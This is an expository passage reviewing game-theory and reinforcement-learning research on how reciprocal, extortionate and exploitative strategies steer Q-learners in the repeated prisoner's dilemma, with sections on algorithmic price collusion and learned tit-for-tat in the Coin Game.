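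A rule can recover well from mistakes but fail to deter a learner that always defects. Magazinnik describes a modified tit-for-tat, taken from Milgrom, North and Weingast, that defects only if the opponent defected in the last round and the player itself cooperated in the round before that. If two players use this rule and one defects by mistake, the other punishes once, the first does not retaliate, and both return to cooperation. Against a learner that defects in every round, however, the rule as stated soon alternates between two rounds of defection and two of cooperation. In the running example, the learner earns 5, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5 and so on. At any γ below 1, this is worth slightly more than earning 3 every round. At γ = 0.9, for example, the values are 30.1 and 30.

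A reciprocal player doesn't need to forgive a Q-learner that has learned to cooperate in both states against tit-for-tat. Such a Q-learner keeps cooperating when tit-for-tat defects, whether to punish the Q-learner's accidental defection or by mistake. Forgiveness is worth its drawbacks when the opponent might also be a reciprocal player, or might be too impatient to accept a payoff of 0 to end the punishment.

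## Steering a learner for one-sided gain

Once a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat, both players earn 3 points a round. The tit-for-tat player could earn 5 in any round by defecting instead, so tit-for-tat may not be the most profitable way to use the learner's adaptability. Bully takes a larger share in chicken by driving straight every time, but in the prisoner's dilemma no constant move gets a learner to cooperate. Littman and Stone suggested that a player could teach the memoryless learner Q0 to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds, and then go back to cooperating. They did not build such a player, and noted that it would need to know the learner's parameters and exact update rule.

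### Teaching, then exploiting

The plan can work because a Q-learner revises its estimates gradually. Suppose a learner keeps one value for each move, considers only immediate payoffs and has a learning rate of 0.1. It currently values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1. If the other player starts to defect, the learner earns 0 each time it cooperates, and the value of cooperating falls by a tenth per round, first to 2.7. After ten rounds it is 1.05, still above the value of defecting. Over those rounds, the other player earns 50 points instead of the 30 it would have earned by cooperating.

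The other player then has to cooperate for a while to raise the value again. In the long run, the learner keeps cooperating if cooperation earns it slightly more than 1 point a round on average, so the other player has to cooperate in slightly more than a third of the rounds. The other player then averages almost 4.33 points a round, while the learner gets little more than it would from permanent mutual defection.

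A fixed schedule would be risky because the learner explores. If it happens to defect while the other player cooperates, it earns 5, and its value for defecting rises from 1 to 1.4. The other player therefore has to track the learner's values and adjust its play to them.

Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, worked out how to do this systematically. Their learner is like Q0 with a discount factor of 0, so it has no memory of past moves and ignores future payoffs. After playing move b and receiving a payoff u, it updates its value for that move:

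new q(b) = old q(b) + α × [u − old q(b)]

It chooses its moves by the softmax rule, as Sandholm and Crites's learners did:

probability of playing b = exp(q(b)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(q(a)/τ) over all moves a

Here τ is the temperature, which Arslantas and colleagues held at 0.01. With two moves, the learner then chooses the higher-valued move 73 per cent of the time if the values differ by 0.01, and more than 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.05.

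The strategic player knows this algorithm, its parameters, its starting Q-values (all zero) and the payoffs, and it sees every move. It can therefore run its own copy of the update and always know the learner's current Q-values. These values determine how likely the learner is to play each move, and the moves then determine the next values. The strategic player thus faces a Markov decision process whose state is the learner's Q-values.

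Because the values vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. Arslantas and colleagues divided the range of each value into 100 equal intervals, which gives 10,000 states for two moves, and solved this simplified problem by dynamic programming. They also proved a bound on the error from this rounding, but in their experiments the bound is larger than the total payoff at stake, so the evidence that the method works comes from simulations.

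In a prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95 per cent of the time. When the strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60 per cent, because the strategic player defected while getting the learner to cooperate. Its utility rose from 0.1041 to 0.2051.

This utility is an average discounted by a factor of 0.8 per round, so the first ten rounds account for about 89 per cent of it. The near-doubling therefore mostly reflects how well the strategic player exploited a learner that had just started from zero, and is little evidence of how it would do in the long run. There was also an unusual amount of cooperation to exploit. By comparison, Littman and Stone's memoryless learners mostly defected against each other.

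The same knowledge can benefit the learners. In a three-player game with shared interests, replacing one of three learners with a strategic player raised everyone's average payoff from 0.1593 to 0.2396. When the strategic player's interests were opposed to the learners', the two remaining learners' average payoff fell from 0.1470 to 0.0810.

### Learners that nobody can lure into cooperating

How much a player can gain this way depends on how the opponent learns. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a learner that picks whichever move would have earned it the most against all of the other player's past moves. They measure the "deception bonus", which is how much more the other player can earn from the best sequence of moves than from the best fixed strategy it could announce in advance.

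In one game, the learner tries to match the other player's choice between two moves. It wins 1 from the other player if it matches and loses 1 if it doesn't, or it can take a tiny safe payoff instead. The other player's best fixed strategy is to mix the two moves evenly, which earns 0. But if the other player alternates between them, the learner keeps betting on the move that has been more frequent so far and loses 1 every second round.

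There is no bonus if the learner has a dominant move, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other player has done, this learner calculates that defecting would have earned more, so nobody can lure it into cooperating and tit-for-tat can't teach it to cooperate. Both can work on a Q-learner because it learns only from the payoffs it has actually received.

Finding the best way to exploit a learner can also be very hard. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that even approximating the best payoff against their learner is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all games is unlikely to exist. The problem can be much simpler in small games. In *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Guo and Mu (2023) analysed two-move games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their learner uses Hedge, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards moves that would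 have done well. They showed that the best play against it repeats in a cycle, except for a short stretch of the game.

### Extortion by a fixed rule

A player can also take the larger share without tracking the learner's values. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of fixed rules that they called zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra behind them. Such a rule gives a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. It forces the two players' long-run average payoffs to satisfy a linear equation, whatever the opponent does. For an extortionate rule, the equation is

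extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (learner's payoff − P)

where χ is the extortion factor. If χ = 3, the extortioner earns three points above the mutual-defection payoff P for every point the learner earns above it.

Press and Dyson give an example with χ = 3 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first two columns of the table give their rule, and the other two show why it works. "Surplus" means payoff minus P.

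| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move (C = 1, D = 0) | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × learner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Hao, Li and Zhou (2018), in *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a simple derivation. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game the changes in the third column must average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column must average zero too. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the learner's.

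If the learner always defects, play ends in permanent mutual defection and both players earn 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so the extortioner averages 3.73 and the learner 1.91. These are the highest averages either can get, so a learner that maximises its own average payoff ends up always cooperating, and the extortioner earns nearly twice as much as it does.

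Tit-for-tat is the member of the same family with χ = 1. As χ grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 4.33 and the learner's approaches 1, the same division as under the teach-and-exploit plan. The learner then has almost no reason to cooperate, which limits how much the extortioner can demand.

A longer memory doesn't help the learner avoid being steered. Press and Dyson proved that, against a player that remembers only the previous round, any strategy with a longer memory has the same average result as some strategy that also remembers only the previous round.

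A learner that discounts future rewards is harder to extort, because the equation concerns undiscounted averages. Solving the Bellman equations for Press and Dyson's example shows that the learner needs a γ of about 0.89 to cooperate after every outcome, whereas two-thirds is enough against tit-for-tat. At γ = 0.9, the advantage of cooperating after mutual cooperation is only 0.03, compared with 0.7 against tit-for-tat. The extortioner's random choices would easily hide such a small difference from a learner with a constant learning rate. The extortioner can lower the required γ to about 0.77 by reacting more sharply, cooperating with probabilities 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0, which enforce the same equation.

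*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) proved that, against rules designed for discounted payoffs, an opponent that keeps changing its strategy to raise its discounted payoff ends up cooperating in every round, whatever strategy it starts with. The result requires T + S to exceed 2P and the discount factor to be high enough for such rules to exist, which means above 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

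### Tests against opponents that adapt

In Press and Dyson's simulations, the opponent adjusted its probabilities of cooperating in small steps that raised its payoff. Against a strategy with an extortion factor of 5, it ended up cooperating fully in all ten versions they plotted, earning 1.59 points while the extortioner earned 3.94. But the simulations always supplied the opponent with the small changes that would raise its payoff, whereas a Q-learner has to find them by trial and error.

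Hao and colleagues tested fixed rules against a form of Q-learning that sees both players' last moves and maximises its long-run average payoff, so impatience plays no part. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, which make a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. They simulated one game for each of four rules. The middle column of the table shows the payoffs when the learner plays its best response:

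| Probability of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Average payoffs at the learner's best response (fixed player, learner) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 2, 2 | The two players' averages stayed almost equal |
| 1, 0.1, 0.6, 0 | 2, 2 | The fixed player was ahead for a long time, but play ended in mutual cooperation |
| 0.3, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Play settled on these payoffs |
| 5/7, 0, 1, 0 | 2.22, 1.33 | The learner's improvements raised the fixed player's payoff by more than its own |

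Under the third rule, the learner does best by alternating between defecting (payoff 3) and cooperating (payoff −1). Only the fourth rule is meant to give the fixed player a lasting advantage. It would give that player just 0.22 more than mutual cooperation, and the learner 0.67 less. These games show that fixed rules can steer a real learning program towards an unequal result, but four single runs can't show how reliably they do so.

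Extortion scores poorly when opponents don't adapt. Hao and colleagues also ran a tournament of 23 strategies, in which an extortioner with a factor of 2 won 19 of its matches but had an average score of only 0.45, tied for last with a player that always defects. Tit-for-tat won no matches and scored 1.44.

McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, studied play while the opponent is still learning. Against tit-for-tat, their adaptive opponent quickly learned to cooperate, and both players' payoffs rose together. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the opponent also learned to cooperate, but learning could be slow and the fixed player's payoff could fall along the way. A rule that keeps payoffs equal throughout is therefore safer for a player that doesn't know how long its opponent will keep learning.

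McAvoy and colleagues also showed that a program can learn such a rule from experience. Their "enforcer" played 100 random opponents in turn and adjusted its strategy to make the two players' long-run payoffs equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. They then paired an enforcer with a policy-gradient learner, which adjusts the probabilities of its moves in the direction that seems to raise its payoff. Rounds with no payoff separated the rounds that counted. Payoffs rose on average over 100 runs, but in some runs the learner made little progress even though the enforcer's rule already rewarded cooperation. An extortioner rewards cooperation less, so it should have even more trouble with such learners.

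### What each method requires

The more a method takes from the learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the more it requires:

| Method | What the player has to know | What the learner has to be like | Average payoffs (player, learner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The learner's last move | Remembers its own last move, γ of at least 2/3 | 3, 3 |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | The payoffs and both last moves | Responds to both last moves, γ of at least 0.77 or 0.89, depending on the rule | 3.73, 1.91 |
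| Teach, then exploit | The payoffs, all moves, the update rule, its parameters and the starting values | Updates its values slowly; needs no memory or patience | Almost 4.33, slightly over 1 |

A tit-for-tat player only has to copy the opponent's last move, so it needs to know that the game is a prisoner's dilemma but not the size of the payoffs. The extortioner has to calculate its probabilities of cooperating from the payoffs. If those probabilities are wrong, it enforces a different relation between the two players' payoffs, or none at all.

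The teach-and-exploit player is the most vulnerable to error. If it defects once too often and the learner comes to value defecting 0.1 more than cooperating, then at τ = 0.01 the learner cooperates by chance only about once in 22,000 rounds. The player then has almost no opportunity to teach it again.

Often a player knows only its own payoffs. According to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), which studies this case, the crucial question is whether the player can work out the learner's payoffs from repeated play. Exploring to learn them takes rounds that the player could otherwise use to compete.

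### How a learner can protect itself

Keeping the learner's algorithm secret makes exploitation harder but may not prevent it. Guo and Mu point out that a player can try to identify an unknown algorithm before exploiting it, and Ahmadi and colleagues give a method for learning to exploit an opponent whose unknown rule depends only on how often the player has made each move.

A better safeguard may be to choose the algorithm with such an opponent in mind. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites an auction result in which the seller can take a buyer's entire gain if the buyer bids with certain standard learning algorithms, even though these have good worst-case guarantees. The paper treats the choice of algorithm as the first move of a larger game, in which the designer commits to an algorithm expecting the opponent to play whatever earns it the most against that algorithm.

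Some learning rules prevent any opponent from earning more than it could by committing to a fixed mix of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, that limit is 1 point a round, because the learner's best reply to any fixed mix is to defect. This protects the learner from exploitation but also rules out mutual cooperation, which would give its opponent 3 points a round.

Another defence is to refuse the extortioner's terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject. Refusing hurts both players, so it makes sense only if the extortioner may notice and lower its demand. If the extortioner has fixed its rule and will not change it, refusing only lowers the learner's own payoff. An ordinary Q-learner can't use this defence deliberately, because it treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment.

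In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable, and called them "unbending". One of them is a generous zero-determinant rule. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player using this rule can ensure that its payoff falls short of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by twice as much as the opponent's does. Against this rule, an extortioner earns 2.2 with an extortion factor of 3 and 2.33 with a factor of 2, and its payoff approaches 3 as the factor falls to 1. An extortioner trying to maximise its payoff therefore has a reason to become fair.

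Until it does, both players earn less than they would if the resisting player always cooperated. With an extortion factor of 3, the resisting player earns 1.4 instead of 1.91, and the extortioner earns 2.2 instead of 3.73.

People seem to resist in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous players did. The participants refused to cooperate fully, which cost them money and cost the extortioners more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment in which people would have earned the most by cooperating every round, against both extortionate and generous programs. Its findings cast doubt on whether selfish learning fully explains how people adapt.

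As Littman and Stone suggested, a learner might also benefit from convincingly pretending not to understand threats. Whether this helps depends on what the other player would do without the threat. In the two-by-three game that illustrated Godfather, the learner earns 3 by giving in to a long enough punishment, but it would earn 5 if the other player gave up on threats and played like Bully. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pretence would backfire, because a player that gave up on teaching the learner would defect and both would earn 1.

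## When both players learn

Tit-for-tat can steer a learner because its rule is fixed. Suppose the tit-for-tat player becomes a Q-learner too, with γ = 0.9, after its opponent has learned to cooperate in every round. While both cooperate, tit-for-tat earns the same as unconditional cooperation, so the player's payoffs give it no reason to keep the rule. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting forever would be worth 50 if the opponent kept cooperating, and cooperating forever would be worth 30, so the player learns to defect. The opponent then earns 0 by cooperating and learns to defect as well, and both end up with 1 a round.

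Two tit-for-tat players that learn have a similar problem. If one defects by accident and the other retaliates, they start taking turns exploiting each other. A patient learner earns more by letting the defection pass, so it stops retaliating, and its opponent can then exploit it.

### The strategies that survive mutual learning

Usui and Ueda asked which strategies two learners could both settle on. The players take turns learning a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. Each player sees both players' last moves, which gives four states. With two possible moves in each state, there are 16 deterministic strategies. For each one, Usui and Ueda assumed that both players use it, solved the Bellman equations, and checked whether it was a best response to itself.

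Only three passed the test for more than isolated parameter values: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, which is also known as Pavlov. The table compares them with tit-for-tat:

| Last round (own move first) | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | C | C | C | D |
| **C, D** | D | D | D | D |
| **D, C** | C | D | D | D |
| **D, D** | D | D | C | D |
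| **Stable if γ is above** | Not stable in general | (T − R)/(T − P) | (T − R)/(R − P) | 0 |

Tit-for-tat passes only if T + S = R + P and γ = (T − R)/(R − S). In the donation game, this value of γ is c/b, which makes a learner facing tit-for-tat indifferent between its two moves.

Pavlov cooperates when the two players' last moves matched and defects when they differed. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects by accident, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves now match, and both cooperate again. The player that defected by accident gains T − R when it defects and loses R − P in the next round. It can't shorten the punishment by cooperating, because their moves would then differ again and the other player would keep defecting.

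A learning player keeps using Pavlov's punishment because punishing is in its own interest. It expects the other player to defect in the next round, so defecting earns it P instead of S and also restores cooperation. By contrast, when one tit-for-tat player punishes another, it prolongs the conflict.

Usui and Ueda also simulated a Q-learner against a fixed Pavlov player, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, which put the threshold for γ at 2/3. As the theory predicts, the learner adopted Pavlov at γ = 0.9 and always defected at γ = 0.2. This confirms the best responses, but because one player was fixed, it doesn't show that two learners would both learn Pavlov.

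With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Pavlov's threshold is 1, so no learner that discounts the future can sustain it. Any fixed one-round punishment, including Pavlov's, is too short for these payoffs. Grim trigger can still be sustained if γ is above 1/2, but a single exploratory defection ends its cooperation. According to Babes and colleagues, players need to remember two rounds to sustain a mutually beneficial equilibrium when the temptation payoff is 5.

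*Kant-Q* (2026) reports a result consistent with this for learners with one-round memory. Pairs of independent Q-learners with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 learned to always defect and earned 1 a round. The test made cooperation hard to learn, though, because the learners explored at a rate of 0.5 for 300,000 steps. Steady cooperation wouldn't be the best strategy even against a tit-for-tat player that chose at random half the time. A learner that usually cooperated could gain 1.75 on average by defecting once and, if it then went back to cooperating, would lose only 1.5 in the next round.

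### How two Q-learners can reach Pavlov

Always defecting is stable at every discount factor, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't mean that learners will reach it. Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners can reach it if their starting values meet certain conditions. In the proof, the two players share one Q-table and begin by defecting in every state.

The experiments use a game from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022). Each player has $2 and can keep it or put it into a pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. At γ = 0.6, mutual defection forever is worth 5 and mutual cooperation forever is worth 9. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth 6.5.

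Suppose that after mutual defection the table values cooperating at 6 and defecting at 7, and that after mutual cooperation it values them at 7.5 and 8. Without exploration, the players then go through three stages:

1. Both defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards 5. When it drops below 6, both players switch to cooperating in that state.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 towards 6.5. When it drops below 7.5, they switch to cooperating in that state too.
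3. They cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so climbs towards 9. They still defect after rounds in which their moves differed, so they have arrived at Pavlov.

The starting values have to be optimistic, within limits. After mutual defection, the value of cooperating has to lie between 5 and 6.5. If it were below 5, the players would never stop defecting. After mutual cooperation, the value of cooperating has to lie between 6.5 and 9 and exceed the value of defecting after mutual defection.

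Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the players reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern of stage 2 with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, lower rates made cooperation more likely, and at ε = 0.2 the players never learned to cooperate. Neural networks trained against a random opponent and then against copies of themselves also learned Pavlov.

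The proof depends heavily on the shared table. Both players switch actions in the same round, so neither has to be the first to cooperate with a defector. Doing so would earn that player 1.8 and lower its estimate for cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but kept switching between strategies.

Other work suggests conditions under which separate learners do well. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations in which pairs cooperated most when they gave weight to both past experience (a low learning rate) and future reward. They sustained this cooperation with the Pavlov strategy. Early exploration can also make starting values less important. In the harmony game studied in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation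 for repeated harmony game*, pairs that began by choosing entirely at random almost always learned unconditional cooperation, whatever their starting values.

### Cooperation without retaliation

Banchio and Mantegazza used the same investment game to study learners with no memory of past moves. These learners can't follow Pavlov or any other rule that retaliates, but in simulations with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, they cooperated much of the time when g was high.

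The cooperation comes in cycles. While both players cooperate, their occasional random defections earn 3.8, which gradually raises their estimates for defecting. Eventually one player comes to prefer defecting, and the other soon follows because cooperating now earns it little. Both then defect in nearly every round, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating stay close to their earlier values because they rarely try it. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and both players return to it at about the same time.

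Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The players explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on both players' moves, so their estimates make the same errors at the same time. For a smoothed version of the process in which both start with the same values, they proved that cooperation can persist only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The game is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, plus $2 for each player, so the right-hand side is 1 − √(c/b). At g = 1.8, cooperating costs 20 cents and gives the other player $1.80, and the limit is 0.67. With ε = 0.1, their formula predicts that the players prefer cooperation about 99 per cent of the time, provided they start from values that lead to cooperation. At g = 1.1, the limit is about 0.095, so the players always end up defecting with ε = 0.1. Memoryless pairs also mostly defected in Littman and Stone's prisoner's dilemma,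 where defecting on a cooperator gained 2 points.

The cycle requires the learner to update its estimate for the move it prefers much faster than its estimate for the other move. A learner that updates both estimates at the same speed, for instance by working out what the other move would have earned, learns that defecting always earns more in the current round. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that such learners avoid the cycle and settle on defection, so better information about the current round leaves these short-sighted players worse off.

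### One agent that leads and follows

A fixed reciprocal player can't exploit an unconditional cooperator, and a plain Q-learner may fail to lead another learner, so Babes and colleagues tried to build an agent that could do both. Their method, social reward shaping, starts a Q-learner with a preference for the Pavlov strategy, which it can unlearn through experience.

Reward shaping adds an imaginary payoff to the real one. The version used here assigns each state x a number Φ(x), called its potential, and adds γΦ(y) − Φ(x) when the learner moves from x to y. Over a sequence of moves these additions largely cancel, so they speed up learning without changing which strategy is best. This has the same effect as starting the Q-values in each state x at Φ(x).

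Babes and colleagues set the potentials to the values of the states when two Pavlov players meet, with T = 4 so that Pavlov is stable. At γ = 0.9, a state in which the last moves matched is worth 30, and one in which they differed is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Both moves start with the same value in each state, but their estimates soon diverge. After mutual cooperation, if the opponent cooperates again, cooperating gives a new estimate of 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and defecting gives 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2. If the learner's table started at zero, these estimates would be just the immediate payoffs, 3 and 4.

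If the opponent cooperates unconditionally, it does not punish the learner for defecting. The value of continuing to defect then rises towards 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and the learner abandons Pavlov.

The experiment tested each strategy against a Q-learner and against a player that always cooperates. Each match lasted 40,000 rounds, of which the last 5,000 counted, and the table summarises 1,000 runs:

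| Strategy | Payoff against a Q-learner: lower quartile | Median | Median payoff against unconditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100 | 0.105 | 3.000 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.507 | 2.781 | 3.965 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 3.000 |
| Q-learning with social reward shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 3.965 |

Shaping hardly changed the median payoff against a Q-learner, but it made bad outcomes rarer. A quarter of runs averaged about 1.5 or less for the plain Q-learner and 2.25 or less for the shaped learner. Tit-for-tat was still a better and more reliable leader than the shaped learner.

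The shaped learner had a learning rate of 0.01 and its opponent 0.02, so the opponent usually adapted first. Babes and colleagues warn that if the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped learner adapts to it and loses its influence. They consider this risk unavoidable for an agent that has to lead and follow at the same time.

### Differences in learning speed within a population

Learning speed can also determine whether a whole population cooperates. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players of a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each player cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and q after its opponent defects, and both probabilities start out random. At every step, all players adjust p and q in the direction that most increases their average payoff against the population.

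When all players learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it reached generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to 0.5.

At the start, the average degree of reciprocity is zero, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff, and the fastest learners soon give it up. Forgiveness disappears throughout the population, but some slow learners still usually answer cooperation with cooperation. This rewards other players for cooperating and eventually makes reciprocity spread. Forgiveness then rises until the degree of reciprocity has dropped to c/b, the level at which cooperating has no effect on a player's payoff.

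Wolfe and Plotkin proved that if forgiveness rises slightly above this balance, a population with equal learning rates never returns to it. Populations with varied rates recovered in all 500 simulations of random disturbances. Random noise in the updates also led a population with equal rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but two isolated players with the same noise still ended in mutual defection. These results therefore give little reason to expect a single pair of learners to preserve reciprocity.

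### Q-learners compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of Q-learners with people in laboratory experiments, some from earlier studies and some of their own with 240 participants. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48. For people, the discount factor was the probability of another round. The Q-learners remembered one round and trained until their strategies had not changed for 100 million rounds, or for a billion rounds at most. The table shows how often each group cooperated:

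| Discount factor | R = 32: Q-learners, people | R = 40: Q-learners, people | R = 48: Q-learners, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.90 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 cases, though four of the differences were not statistically significant. With R at 40 or 48 and a discount factor of at least 0.9, people mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The Q-learners often used either Pavlov or a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players using that second strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as in the second stage of Bertrand and colleagues' proof. The strategy became so common at R = 48 that Q-learners cooperated less at a discount factor of 0.95 than at 0.9.

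At a discount factor of 0.95, increasing random exploration fiftyfold raised cooperation to 85 per cent for R = 40 and 91 per cent for R = 48, but lowered it to 8 per cent for R = 32. Kasberger and colleagues find the drop puzzling because they count Pavlov as an equilibrium at R = 32. By Usui and Ueda's condition, it isn't one, because a defection followed by Pavlov's punishment earns 50 + 25 = 75, more than the 64 from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

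The results also depend on Q-learners keeping the same partner. When Kasberger and colleagues put ten Q-learners in a group and changed their partners after each game, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except when the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Grim trigger then replaced Pavlov as the main cooperative strategy.

### When cooperation harms customers

If the two players are competing firms, cooperating can mean keeping prices high, and punishing a defection can mean starting a price war. Cooperating earns the firms more at their customers' expense, and neither firm's payoff includes the customers' losses. Bertrand and colleagues note that in Germany's retail petrol market, pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where several competitors used them.

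In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) begin with the US government's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which alleged that the company's software helped landlords coordinate rent increases. They propose a training method called CURB, which discourages pricing programs from retaliating. CURB lowers a program's reward in proportion to how much its behavior after a rival defects differs from its behavior after a rival cooperates. They measure this difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action. With two moves, this distance is |p − q|, the absolute value of the degree of reciprocity.

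With two players, a large enough penalty provably rules out any equilibrium in which the threat of punishment sustains high prices. Two programs could still settle on high prices unconditionally, so CURB also adds artificial experiences in which a program undercuts its rival and goes unpunished.

In simulated price competition, Sivachandran and Paleja measured collusion on a scale from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for the profits of a full cartel. Ordinary Q-learners scored 0.88, and those trained with both artificial experiences and a penalty weight of 0.2 scored 0.003. A weight of 0.05 had little effect. At the 0.2 weight, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the artificial experiences alone barely reduced it. The combined method also worked when firms chose quantities instead of prices. With three firms, it needed a weight of 0.5.

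CURB changes each firm's learning program, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to install it voluntarily. Its proof also covers only collusion that depends on punishment, but the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza found can keep prices high without any retaliation to penalise. Their analysis suggests addressing those cycles by giving the programs enough information to work out what other prices would have earned.

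## Agents that learn to reward and punish in larger environments

In a two-by-two game, a reciprocal player can tell from the payoff matrix which of its moves rewards the learner and which punishes it. In larger environments, individual moves aren't labeled as rewards or punishments. On a grid, for example, a player takes hundreds of small steps, and a single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection.

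The usual test case is the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair earns the most if each player collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that cooperation is a pattern of play over many steps rather than a single move. A reciprocal player has to work out what that pattern looks like, recognise it in its partner, and respond in kind.

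### Tit-for-tat built from learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, reduced the problem to two options again. Their rule, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, first learns two complete policies by playing both sides of the game in simulation. To learn the cooperative policy, both simulated players receive the sum of the two players' rewards. To learn the selfish policy, each receives only its own. With a real partner, the program then proceeds as follows:

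1. Start with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, estimate how much the partner gained, now and later, compared with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen.
3. Add these gains to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, simulate the game ahead to find the shortest period of selfish play that would cost the partner more than the total times a safety factor.
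5. Reset the total to zero, play the selfish policy for that long, and return to cooperation.

In the experiments, the threshold was 1 point and the safety factor 4, so a partner that had gained 2 points would lose at least 8. In matches of 1,000 steps, two cooperative players earned 69 points each and two selfish players earned 2 each. Each player therefore earns about 0.067 points a step less when both are selfish than when both cooperate, and an 8-point punishment would take about 120 steps, ignoring discounting. Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, the rule sets the length of the punishment in advance. A higher threshold makes the rule more tolerant of errors in its estimates but lets a careful partner cheat more before the rule responds.

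The table shows what a player earned with each policy against three kinds of partner:

| Player's policy | Partner always cooperative | Partner always selfish | Partner uses approximate Markov tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 69 | −56 | 66 |
| **Selfish** | 108 | 2 | 33 |

Selfish play earns more than cooperation against an unconditional cooperator, but only half as much against approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Two players using the rule earned 63 points each, so they rarely punished each other by mistake. The rule still lost 14 points to a selfish partner, because it can respond only after it detects cheating.

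A strict grim trigger did badly. It turned selfish for good after any action its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. With a cooperative partner, it scored 109 to the partner's −56, almost the same as a selfish player would. The two programs had learned to cooperate separately, so small differences in how they moved set off the punishment.

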